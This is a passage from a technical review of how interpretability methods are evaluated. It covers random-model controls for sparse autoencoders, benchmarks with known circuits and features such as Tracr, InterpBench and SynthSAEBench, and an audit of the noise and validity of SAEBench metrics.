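Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance of any latent being allowed to point exactly at a given feature is practically zero, but a latent doesn't have to point exactly at a feature to be useful for detecting or editing it.

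The stricter versions are harder to dismiss. With the limit raised to 0.95, a latent could reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a perpendicular direction. The variance explained fell to 0.691, but the RAVEL score was still 0.681, compared with 0.720 for the fully trained SAE. A researcher could not tell from that RAVEL score alone that the directions were mostly random.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that scale explains some of this. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance, and both sparse probing and RAVEL select the latents that work best. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluations rather than a verdict on SAEs, and propose that new SAE designs be required to clearly beat these controls.

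### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on several versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced the weights in each part of the network with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised the rest in the same way. A third used the model before any training.

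They also included a control on which the metrics should fail. It used the trained model but replaced each input token's vector with fresh random noise every time, so that a word had no consistent representation.

To score the interpretability of each SAE latent, a language model described it, and a judge then decided whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In smaller models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Reconstruction measures such as variance explained were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. Loss recovered was uninformative because a randomised model predicts text very badly with or without an SAE.

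A random network can yield readable latents because its input is still readable. The word "bank" enters the network as the same vector each time, and random layers transform it consistently, so an SAE can learn a latent for "bank". The description "the word bank" then predicts perfectly when the latent is active, even though the network did not learn the feature it describes.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the models. For each latent, they took the passages that activated it most and computed the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token $t$. They then calculated the entropy:

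$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and entropy rises as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained models, entropy increased in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract ideas. In random models, it stayed low. The noise control also had high entropy, so entropy isn't a direct measure of abstraction, but it does show that two sets of latents can have similar interpretability scores and very different contents.

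Given these experiments, a good interpretability score is evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned only if a random version of the same model scores clearly worse. The experiments don't show that SAEs fail on trained models, since an SAE that finds word-level structure in a random network is describing that network correctly.

### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a progress update, *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research*. SAEs had given disappointing results on a probing task relevant to safety, and the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite the update alongside AxBench as evidence that other approaches often outperform SAEs in practice.

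The decision was significant because the team had trained Gemma Scope, the SAEs that most of these comparisons used. However, it was not independent of the study of 113 datasets, because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote both publications, which came out within weeks of each other. The two are best read as one group of researchers reaching a conclusion from two sets of experiments.

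The team kept working on SAEs and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. Three people who had co-written the negative results also worked on its technical paper. Other groups also continued, including the one behind the Qwen-Scope SAEs of 2026. The release of Gemma Scope 2 suggests that the team still considered SAEs worth having, even if it doubted that research on better ones should come first.

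### The case for discovery

The defence of SAEs against MIB's results also applies to these comparisons, because they start from concepts that someone has already named and so don't measure discovery. A method that is worse than a linear probe at detecting French could still be the only one that leads a researcher to check for it.

Wu and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that their supervised methods need the concepts to be known beforehand, and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. AxBench is an example, since its list of concepts came from descriptions of SAE latents. But a supervised method can add a new concept without retraining everything else, so the SAE no longer has an advantage once someone has thought of the concept.

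Kantamneni and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, because they also used SAEs to look for unknown problems in their datasets. In one dataset, the task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. A latent that did well on this task responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop, while the human texts often ended with a space. A probe could therefore succeed at the task without learning anything about style.

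The other case was CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but it was also active on many that the dataset called grammatical. When the researchers read these, most really were ungrammatical. They then had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with the dataset's label on 25% of them. (When CoLA's creators had people check the labels, the disagreement was 13%, so the language models may have been too strict.)

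On the sentences whose labels the vote overturned, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. This makes sense because the SAE learned its latents without CoLA's labels, while the probes were trained on those labels, including the mistaken ones. It is one of the few results in which an SAE clearly beat a baseline at something a researcher might want to do.

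Kantamneni and colleagues count both cases, CoLA's labels and ChatGPT's writing, against SAEs because logistic regression led them to the same conclusions. Where a logistic regression classifier disagreed with CoLA's labels, they also found ungrammatical sentences. When they ran the classifier for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. They grant that SAEs still have two advantages. Sites such as Neuronpedia already have descriptions of SAE features, and an SAE can split a classifier's decision into several reasons, while logistic regression gives only one direction.

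Kantamneni and colleagues also mention other studies in which SAEs helped find and remove bias in a classifier and identify undesirable features in a model trained to predict people's preferences. Each study examined a single case in detail, and the baselines varied in quality.

The random controls make the discovery argument harder to test, because a readable description alone can't count as a discovery. A researcher has to confirm it some other way, as Kantamneni and colleagues did by checking the data. But they ran their comparison with logistic regression after the SAE had shown them what to look for. The comparison shows that the baseline could confirm the faults, but leaves open whether anyone using it alone would have noticed them.

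## Benchmarks in which the right answer is known

Researchers can check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer by testing it on a transformer built to follow a known program, or on artificial activations generated from a known list of features. Both differ from a language model in ways that might matter. When researchers ranked circuit-finding methods by their performance on a known circuit, the ranking agreed fairly well with the ranking on one ordinary model but not at all with the ranking on another. In tests on known features, Matryoshka SAEs did best among the SAEs, but no SAE detected the features as well as a supervised probe.

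### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest way to know which algorithm a network uses is to write the algorithm into its weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Operations that treat each position separately become MLPs, and operations that move information between positions become attention heads.

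One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text "xacx", the answers at the four positions are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each token with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to each position. Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. It lists the values each operation can produce, which is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the text are limited.
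3. It translates each operation into an MLP or an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns the parts to layers, so that each operation comes after the ones it depends on.
5. It reserves a separate set of directions in the residual stream for each variable, perpendicular to all the others.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

In the compiled model, one MLP marks the "x" tokens and one attention head computes the average. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. A researcher can therefore check a proposed circuit against the exact answer.

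Such a model is much tidier than a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, and its variables don't share directions, so there is no superposition. A method that only picked out the components with nonzero weights could find the circuit here and still be useless on a language model. Lindner and colleagues also tried compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces some variables to overlap, but components that were entirely zero stay in the model.

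### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, kept the known programs but replaced the compiled weights with trained ones. They start with a new transformer and assign each part of the program to one of its components. Some attention heads get no part. Training then reduces three losses:

- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes on the network.
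- The interchange loss applies when an assigned component receives its activation from another input. It penalises the network if its answer differs from the program's answer after the matching swap.
- The strictness loss applies when an unassigned component receives its activation from another input. It penalises any change in the answer.

An earlier training method lacked the strictness loss, so components outside the intended circuit could still affect the output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does this correctly, but one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. The network always gives the right answer, and swapping the assigned component has exactly the predicted effect. But swapping only one of the spare components changes the answer, so the network's real circuit is larger than the intended one. Gupta and colleagues found such effects from components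 outside the intended circuit in models they trained with the earlier method.

InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 that follow small programs and one that follows a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task with Mary, John and the apple. The researchers trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until each model passed every interchange and strictness test on the validation data. In the example they plotted, the weights were distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

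Even when the circuit is known, it is correct only for some kinds of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero, some outside the circuit mattered. The strictness loss allows this because if a head outside the circuit always adds the same vector, swapping in its output from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes a vector that later layers may rely on. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

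The programs also specify what each component does, so they can be used to check explanations of the components as well as their locations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test whether AI agents can explain the components of a circuit and how they connect.

### Scoring edges against the answer key

When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a method by how well it ranks the circuit's edges above the others. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside it. Suppose two true edges score 0.9 and 0.4, and three other edges score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true edge scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6,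 or about 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but it can make a poor circuit look good. If a model has 20 true edges and 980 others, an AUROC of 0.9 means that a true edge ranks below 98 false ones on average. A researcher who kept the top 20 edges might get mostly false ones.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on their 16 main models. ACDC, which patches edges and discards those with little effect, performed best, although EAP with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain EAP did badly. They found that gradients in their models were very small, perhaps because training had continued until the models passed every test. The small gradients may have handicapped EAP for a reason that has little to do with language models.

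*MIB* includes one model of this kind, which its authors trained themselves to follow the simplified IOI circuit. It has six layers with four attention heads each. The table compares the AUROC on this model with CMD, for which lower is better, on two ordinary models doing IOI. (The CMD scores come from a different version of the paper than those given earlier, and a few differ.)

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
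|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP, optimal ablations | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| IFR | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Neuron selection, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random circuits | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
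| Neuron selection | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Excluding random circuits, the ranking of methods by AUROC on the known circuit has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with the ranking on Qwen-2.5 (1 would mean identical rankings) and about zero with the ranking on GPT-2. The known-circuit and GPT-2 rankings differ most on edge activation patching, which was the best method on GPT-2 but did worse than random on the known circuit. Patching edges can't fully explain that poor result, since ACDC also patches edges and performed best on Gupta and colleagues' models.

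On ordinary models, EAP generally had a better CMD with counterfactual values than with averages, but MIB's test is biased towards counterfactual values. When the right answer is known, AUROC avoids this bias by comparing edges directly with the answer key, and averages did slightly better on this measure. This suggests that some of the advantage of counterfactual values comes from the way MIB tests circuits.

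The evidence is thin, however, because it comes from one small model. Random scores should average 0.5, but random circuits scored 0.44, so chance can apparently move an AUROC by about 0.06 here. The gap between 0.78 and 0.73 could therefore be due to chance, but the gap between EAP-IG-activations and edge activation patching is much too large to dismiss as chance.

### Known features

Board games were an early source of known features for testing SAEs. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models that had learned chess or Othello from lists of moves. The moves determine the position of every piece, so researchers can check whether a latent is active exactly when, say, a knight is on a certain square. But a model might represent the game in some other way, in which case an SAE that described the model correctly would score lower.

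SynthSAEBench avoids this problem because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate its activations without a model. Their standard dataset, SynthSAEBench-16k, has far more features than earlier artificial tests, many of which had fewer than ten.

#### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

The features are 16,384 random directions of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions, adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap. A feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. This is plausible because overlap rises slowly with the number of features and falls as dimensions are added.

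The generator then makes each activation as follows:

1. It draws a random number for each feature from a bell curve and activates the feature if the number is above a threshold. A feature meant to be active 2.5% of the time has a threshold of 1.96. The target rates range from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. The random numbers are weakly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.
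2. It applies the rules of a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, in which each feature has four children down to a depth of three, and these contain 10,880 of the features. A child can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". At most one child of the same parent can be active at a time.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5. A child's strength also depends on its parent's, so if "dog" is 20% stronger than usual, "golden retriever" is too.
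4. It multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results.

The hierarchy would make child features too rare, so the generator raises their rates in advance. If a parent is active 10% of the time and its child should be active 2% of the time, the child starts with a rate of 20%. The generator then raises this rate further to allow for competition among siblings.

The activation that the SAE receives is

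$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is inactive) and $b$ is a constant vector. About 34 features are active at a time. The SAE sees only $a$ and has to work out the directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter as many as there are features, because SAEs trained on language models are probably also too small to represent every feature. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU.

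#### GT-MCC and GT-F1

The benchmark has two main scores, which Chanin calls GT-MCC and GT-F1 in the audit of SAEBench. (GT stands for ground truth.) GT-MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, measures whether the SAE learned the right directions. It pairs latents with true features one to one, in the way that gives the highest total similarity, then averages over the pairs:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

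Here $L$ is the number of latents, $N$ is the number of true features, and $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, scaled to length 1.

GT-F1 measures whether latents are active at the right times. It matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction and calculates

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ (precision) is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is really present, and $R$ (recall) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active. GT-F1 is the average over all latents.

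The two scores can disagree. Suppose there are only two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE learns both directions exactly, but each latent is active for only half of its feature's occurrences and never when the feature is absent. Its GT-MCC is 1, but its GT-F1 is about 0.67 (precision 1, recall 0.5). Another SAE learns the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), but each latent is active exactly when its feature is present. Its GT-MCC is 0.8 and its GT-F1 is 1. The second SAE would be better for detecting a concept, while the first has the right directions for adding one to a model's activations.

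#### Which designs did well

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds for each setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1 despite reconstructing activations poorly, much as they had on SAEBench. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs performed about equally well.

The Matryoshka result has two weaknesses. Many of the Matryoshka SAEs' latents were rarely active at low L0, so the researchers designed a new auxiliary loss for these SAEs, which improved their scores. Two-thirds of the features also belong to trees, and Matryoshka's nested training suits hierarchies. The lead held up in most of the variations tested, including deeper trees, but none removed the trees altogether. When the researchers made the strength of each feature vary widely, basic ReLU SAEs had the best GT-MCC.

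Even the best SAEs reached a GT-F1 of only about 0.88. Raising L0 made latents miss fewer occurrences of their features but also activate more often when the features were absent. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. The probes also benefited from a threshold tuned for each feature, but their success shows that superposition had not destroyed the information needed to detect those features. Like a probe, an SAE's encoder compares a weighted sum with a threshold to decide whether a latent is active, so in principle it could have matched the probes on those features, but training without labels didn't produce an encoder that did.

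#### A failure hidden by good reconstruction

The most informative failure was the Matching Pursuit SAE, which explained more variance than any other design but had poor GT-MCC and GT-F1 scores. It chooses latents one at a time, finding the one whose direction best matches the activation, subtracting its contribution and repeating the search on what remains.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. More overlap made reconstruction worse for every design except Matching Pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed better even as their GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. They were apparently using accidental overlaps to describe what remained after each subtraction, without learning the true features. Researchers could not have shown this on a language model, because they cannot change how much its features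 overlap or compare latents with the true features.

Stronger correlations between features caused a milder version of the same problem. Most SAEs explained more variance but had slightly lower GT-F1 scores, which fits earlier findings that SAEs mix correlated features in a single latent.

### What a failure on artificial data implies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs rest on the assumption that features are directions and that activations are sums of them, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench. If an SAE design fails there, they argue, it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Such a failure also can't be explained by nonlinear features, which defenders of SAEs often blame for poor results on real models.

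The argument is sound only if the artificial data are easier than real data in every way that matters, not just in being linear. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, the strength of their correlations or the shape of their hierarchy. They also calculate that features overlap substantially more in SynthSAEBench than even trillions of features would in a modern large model, which has many more dimensions. A design that fails because of overlap might therefore do better on such a model. Overlap seems unlikely to fully explain the failure of Matching Pursuit SAEs, since they also combine good reconstruction with poor SAEBench scores on language models.

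Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about circuits, saying that methods that fail on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced models. The argument is weaker for circuits because the InterpBench models had unusually small gradients, which an ordinary model need not have, so plain EAP's failure on them may be weak evidence of how it performs elsewhere. Edge activation patching's opposite results on MIB's known circuit and on GPT-2 also suggest that failure on one small model is a poor reason to discard a method. They aren't a strict counterexample, because a good CMD doesn't prove that a method found GPT-2's true circuit.

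Success on artificial data proves less than failure does. An SAE could recover all of SynthSAEBench's features and still misdescribe a model that represents days of the week on a circle. It might use a separate latent for each part of the circle, and GT-MCC could not be used to check whether this was right, because there is no single true direction to compare the latents with. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list this limitation and add that the benchmark leaves out any properties of real networks that nobody has thought to include.

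SynthSAEBench's main evidence that its results carry over to language models is that it reproduces several findings from them, such as the Matryoshka advantage and the gap between SAEs and probes. This is encouraging, but these findings predate the benchmark. A correct prediction about an SAE design that nobody had yet tried on a language model would be stronger evidence.

### Transformers with built-in sparsity

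A compromise is to train a real language model whose parts are already sparse. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) does this with a five-layer model trained on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at a time. The MLP's output is therefore exactly a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of description an SAE tries to recover. Unlike SynthSAEBench, this model learned its features from language.

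The model provides known right answers only if its neurons have identifiable meanings. Korznikov and colleagues tested 100 of its neurons with automated interpretability, and the neurons scored 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. Neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well scored 0.605. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary one, which gives some idea of how many extra neurons sparsity requires.

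They then compared SAEs with transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, matching the MLP's neurons. For each true output vector, they found the most similar learned direction. The similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random directions would score a little under 0.25, so the SAE had learned something, but it was far from recovering the neurons despite having the right width and sparsity.

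This comparison favours the transcoder because its formula is almost identical to the MLP's. In principle, it could copy the MLP exactly, which would be impossible in an ordinary model with many neurons active at once. The SAE also does not receive the MLP's input. The SAE's low score is therefore more informative than the size of the transcoder's lead.

The model also lets researchers study circuits made of individual neurons. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. But when the researchers removed those 11, the model still gave "eat" 20% of its original probability, so the other neurons could partly produce the prediction without them.

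Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to imitate the sparse one, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse neurons. An SAE trained on the dense copy would have to separate features in superposition learned from language, and its results could perhaps be checked against the sparse neurons. But the sparse neurons might not be the right answer for the dense copy, since a dense network could learn to give the same outputs in a different way.

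## How noisy and how valid the scores are

A metric can be noisy, giving the same SAE a different score on each run, or invalid, measuring something other than quality even if its scores are repeatable. Chanin tested SAEBench for both problems in the May 2026 audit and concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. Most of the other metrics could tell very different SAEs apart but not similar ones. Circuit research has a related problem, because the edges in a circuit often change when researchers use a different sample of examples.

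The audit is a preprint by a single author, Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench and worked on its absorption metric. Chanin also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, which supplies the audit's known answers. The criticism of SAEBench is more credible because a co-author has little to gain from showing that it is unreliable. But the audit also relies on SynthSAEBench to evaluate other metrics, and an outsider might have questioned that benchmark more. Chanin released the code and the SAEs, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

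The audit covers both versions of sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which Chanin regards as a test for one fault rather than a measure of overall quality.

### Running the same evaluation again

Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on the same Gemma Scope SAE (about 65,000 latents, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B). Any difference between the scores is therefore noise in the metric. In the table, relative noise is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

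| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative noise | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
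| RAVEL, cause score | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before a researcher can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise. If a single run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Because Chanin estimated $s$ from only five runs, the usual multiplier of 1.96 rises to about 2.78:

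$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For TPP with 50 deleted latents, the smallest difference between two SAEs that single runs could detect is 3.93 × 0.021, or about 0.083. The SAE's average score was only 0.094, so a second SAE would have to score about 0.177, nearly twice as much, to be measurably better. With 20 deleted latents, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasised, the average is 0.045 and the smallest detectable difference is 0.063, so a second SAE would need more than double the score.

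RAVEL's combined score is far less noisy than the cause and isolation scores that it averages. Each of those has a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it has one of 0.001. When one score rises, the other must therefore fall by almost the same amount. Presumably some runs train a mask that transfers more latents, which helps change the intended fact but also disturbs the others. Researchers can therefore trust small differences in the combined score, but not in the cause or isolation score alone.

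The amount of noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 Small and one for Llama-3.1, and suggests that standard deviations vary by up to a factor of about two. TPP's standard deviation varied more than that. With 50 deleted latents, it was 0.025 on a smaller Gemma SAE and 0.003 on the Llama SAE. Anyone using these thresholds on another model should measure the noise there first.

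Averaging several runs reduces the noise. By Chanin's formula, the threshold falls to about 2.3 standard deviations with three runs per SAE and about 1.5 with five. (The audit's text gives 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) For TPP with 50 latents, five runs would lower the threshold from 0.083 to about 0.03.

Noise alone is not a reason to reject SCR. Hierarchical SAEs led on SCR by 30–40% in SAEBench. At a score of around 0.26, even a 30% gap is about 0.08, well above the threshold of about 0.03 for 20 deleted latents. The meaning of a higher SCR score is a more serious question.

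### Scores during training

An SAE should get better as it trains, so a good metric should generally rise. Chanin trained two BatchTopK SAEs and two Matryoshka SAEs, with either 50 or 100 active latents per token. Each SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens, three times as many as in SAEBench, and Chanin ran the metrics on 28 checkpoints of each.

Sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score rose during training, while SCR and TPP with 500 deleted latents fell. TPP rose for all four SAEs when the evaluation deleted 10 latents or fewer, and fell for all four when it deleted 50 or more. Even with 10 deleted latents, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. For one of them, the trend was a drop of about 0.09 over the run, which is large given that the Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.174 on SCR.

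Scores fall after the early part of training, but this doesn't support Chanin's conclusion that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The measured trends leave out the first 100 million tokens. In another of the audit's tests, which deleted 10 latents, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics, while a trained SAE scored 0.208 on SCR and 0.046 on TPP.

A falling SCR score could also be correct. The training loss rewards faults such as absorption, so longer training might spread a concept over more latents even as reconstruction improves. Comparing checkpoints can't show whether the drop is correct because nobody knows the true quality of these SAEs.

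Chanin also checked how clearly each metric separated the four SAEs, by dividing the spread between their average scores by the typical jitter between checkpoints. The ratio was about 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes and about 3 to 4 for ordinary sparse probing. SCR did fairly well, with ratios of 3.5 to 3.9 when it deleted 20 latents or fewer. The ratio was 2.6 for RAVEL's combined score and 1.8 for automated interpretability. A high ratio doesn't make a metric valid. Reconstruction error had the highest ratio, but on artificial data the Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best while learning the features poorly.

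#### Similar SAEs

Most SAE research compares small variations on one design, so Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs. They differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the training procedure drew at random at each step. Chanin trained each variant from three random starting points, for 300 million tokens, and divided the variation in each metric into three parts:

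$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

$V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the four variants' averages. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training runs of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between checkpoints of the same run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin treated a share above 0.20 as reliable evidence of a difference between variants.

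Only seven of the 34 scores passed: three that measure reconstruction, the share of latents that are not dead, sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. For ordinary sparse probing with one latent, the choice of variant explained only 5% of the variation, while the training seed explained 71%. If a researcher trained each variant only once, differences in this score would mostly reflect the seed.

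For nine of the 34 scores (26%), including SCR and TPP with 10 deleted latents, each of the three seeds gave a different winner. Chanin points out that if winners were random, this would happen about 38% of the time.

The variants may be about equally good, in which case there was no important difference for the metrics to detect. The differences in reconstruction were consistent across seeds, but they were small and may not matter for anything else. Even so, the experiment shows that researchers can't use most SAEBench scores to choose between variants this similar unless they train several SAEs for each one.

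The metrics also disagreed about which of the similar SAEs was best. The average rank correlation between metrics was moderate (0.44) for the four very different SAEs, but close to zero (0.08) for the four Matryoshka variants. Sparse probing with one latent had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing with ten. A correlation based on four SAEs is very imprecise, and Karvonen and colleagues chose varied metrics on purpose, so some disagreement is expected, but two settings of the same metric should agree better than this.

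### Comparing scores with known answers

To check what the metrics measure, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, on SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Chanin also added a perfect oracle. Its 4,096 directions exactly match those of the first 4,096 features, which are generally the most common, and its latents always have the right values.

Sparse probing, SCR and TPP can run on artificial data. A sparse probing task might be to predict whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether at least one of two features is. The second kind stands in for a human concept such as "the letter L", which a model might represent with separate features for uppercase and lowercase. For TPP, Chanin replaced professions with groups of four features that had the same parent. RAVEL needs a real model to edit and automated interpretability needs real text, so neither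 could be included.

The table shows the rank correlation between each metric and GT-MCC, which measures how well an SAE's directions match the true ones. The number of latents is how many the probe uses or the evaluation deletes.

| Metric and task | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16), single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16), combinations | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
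| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500), features outside the first 4,096 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, but it saturated. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although their GT-MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is therefore easier to identify a poor SAE with sparse probing than to choose between two good ones.

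TPP did badly. With 10 deleted latents, its scores were almost unrelated to GT-MCC. The relationship was stronger when the tasks used features outside the first 4,096, which the SAEs mostly had no room to learn. TPP scores also correlated negatively (−0.49 to −0.69) with GT-F1, which measures whether latents are active at the right times.

#### The oracle's low SCR score

With 10 deleted latents, the oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although no SAE could represent its 4,096 features better. With 500 deleted latents, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower.

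Chanin doesn't fully explain this, but the fixed number of deletions is a likely cause. The misleading signal in these tasks was one feature or a combination of two. The oracle has one latent per feature, so one or two deletions remove the signal. The evaluation still deletes eight or nine more latents, some of which may carry information that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads each feature over several latents would lose less of this information when ten are deleted. This would also explain why the correlation gets worse as the number of deletions rises.

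Chanin's result may partly depend on how simple the artificial concepts are. Gender in a language model probably involves many features, such as pronouns, names and family words, so deleting 10 or 20 latents might be appropriate for it. With 10 deletions, SCR's correlation is 0.65, about as good as sparse probing's with one latent. Chanin reports that the correlation was still positive with 20. The case against SCR is therefore much stronger for large numbers of deletions than for small ones.

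However, SCR was also inconsistent when Chanin changed the artificial data. With 10 deletions, the correlation was 0.90 when the features varied more in strength, but −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. Each figure comes from only five trained SAEs, so neither is precise. Nobody knows which version of the data is closest to a real language model, so researchers can't assume that SCR works on real models.

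### What remains of the Matryoshka advantage

Matryoshka SAEs led on five of SAEBench's metrics. Without SCR and TPP, three are left: absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing.

The large lead on absorption has not been challenged, but only because Chanin did not audit that metric. Nobody checked in these tests how much absorption scores change between runs or whether they track the true quality of an SAE. Still, the size of the gap and the design of the nested loss are good reasons to trust the result.

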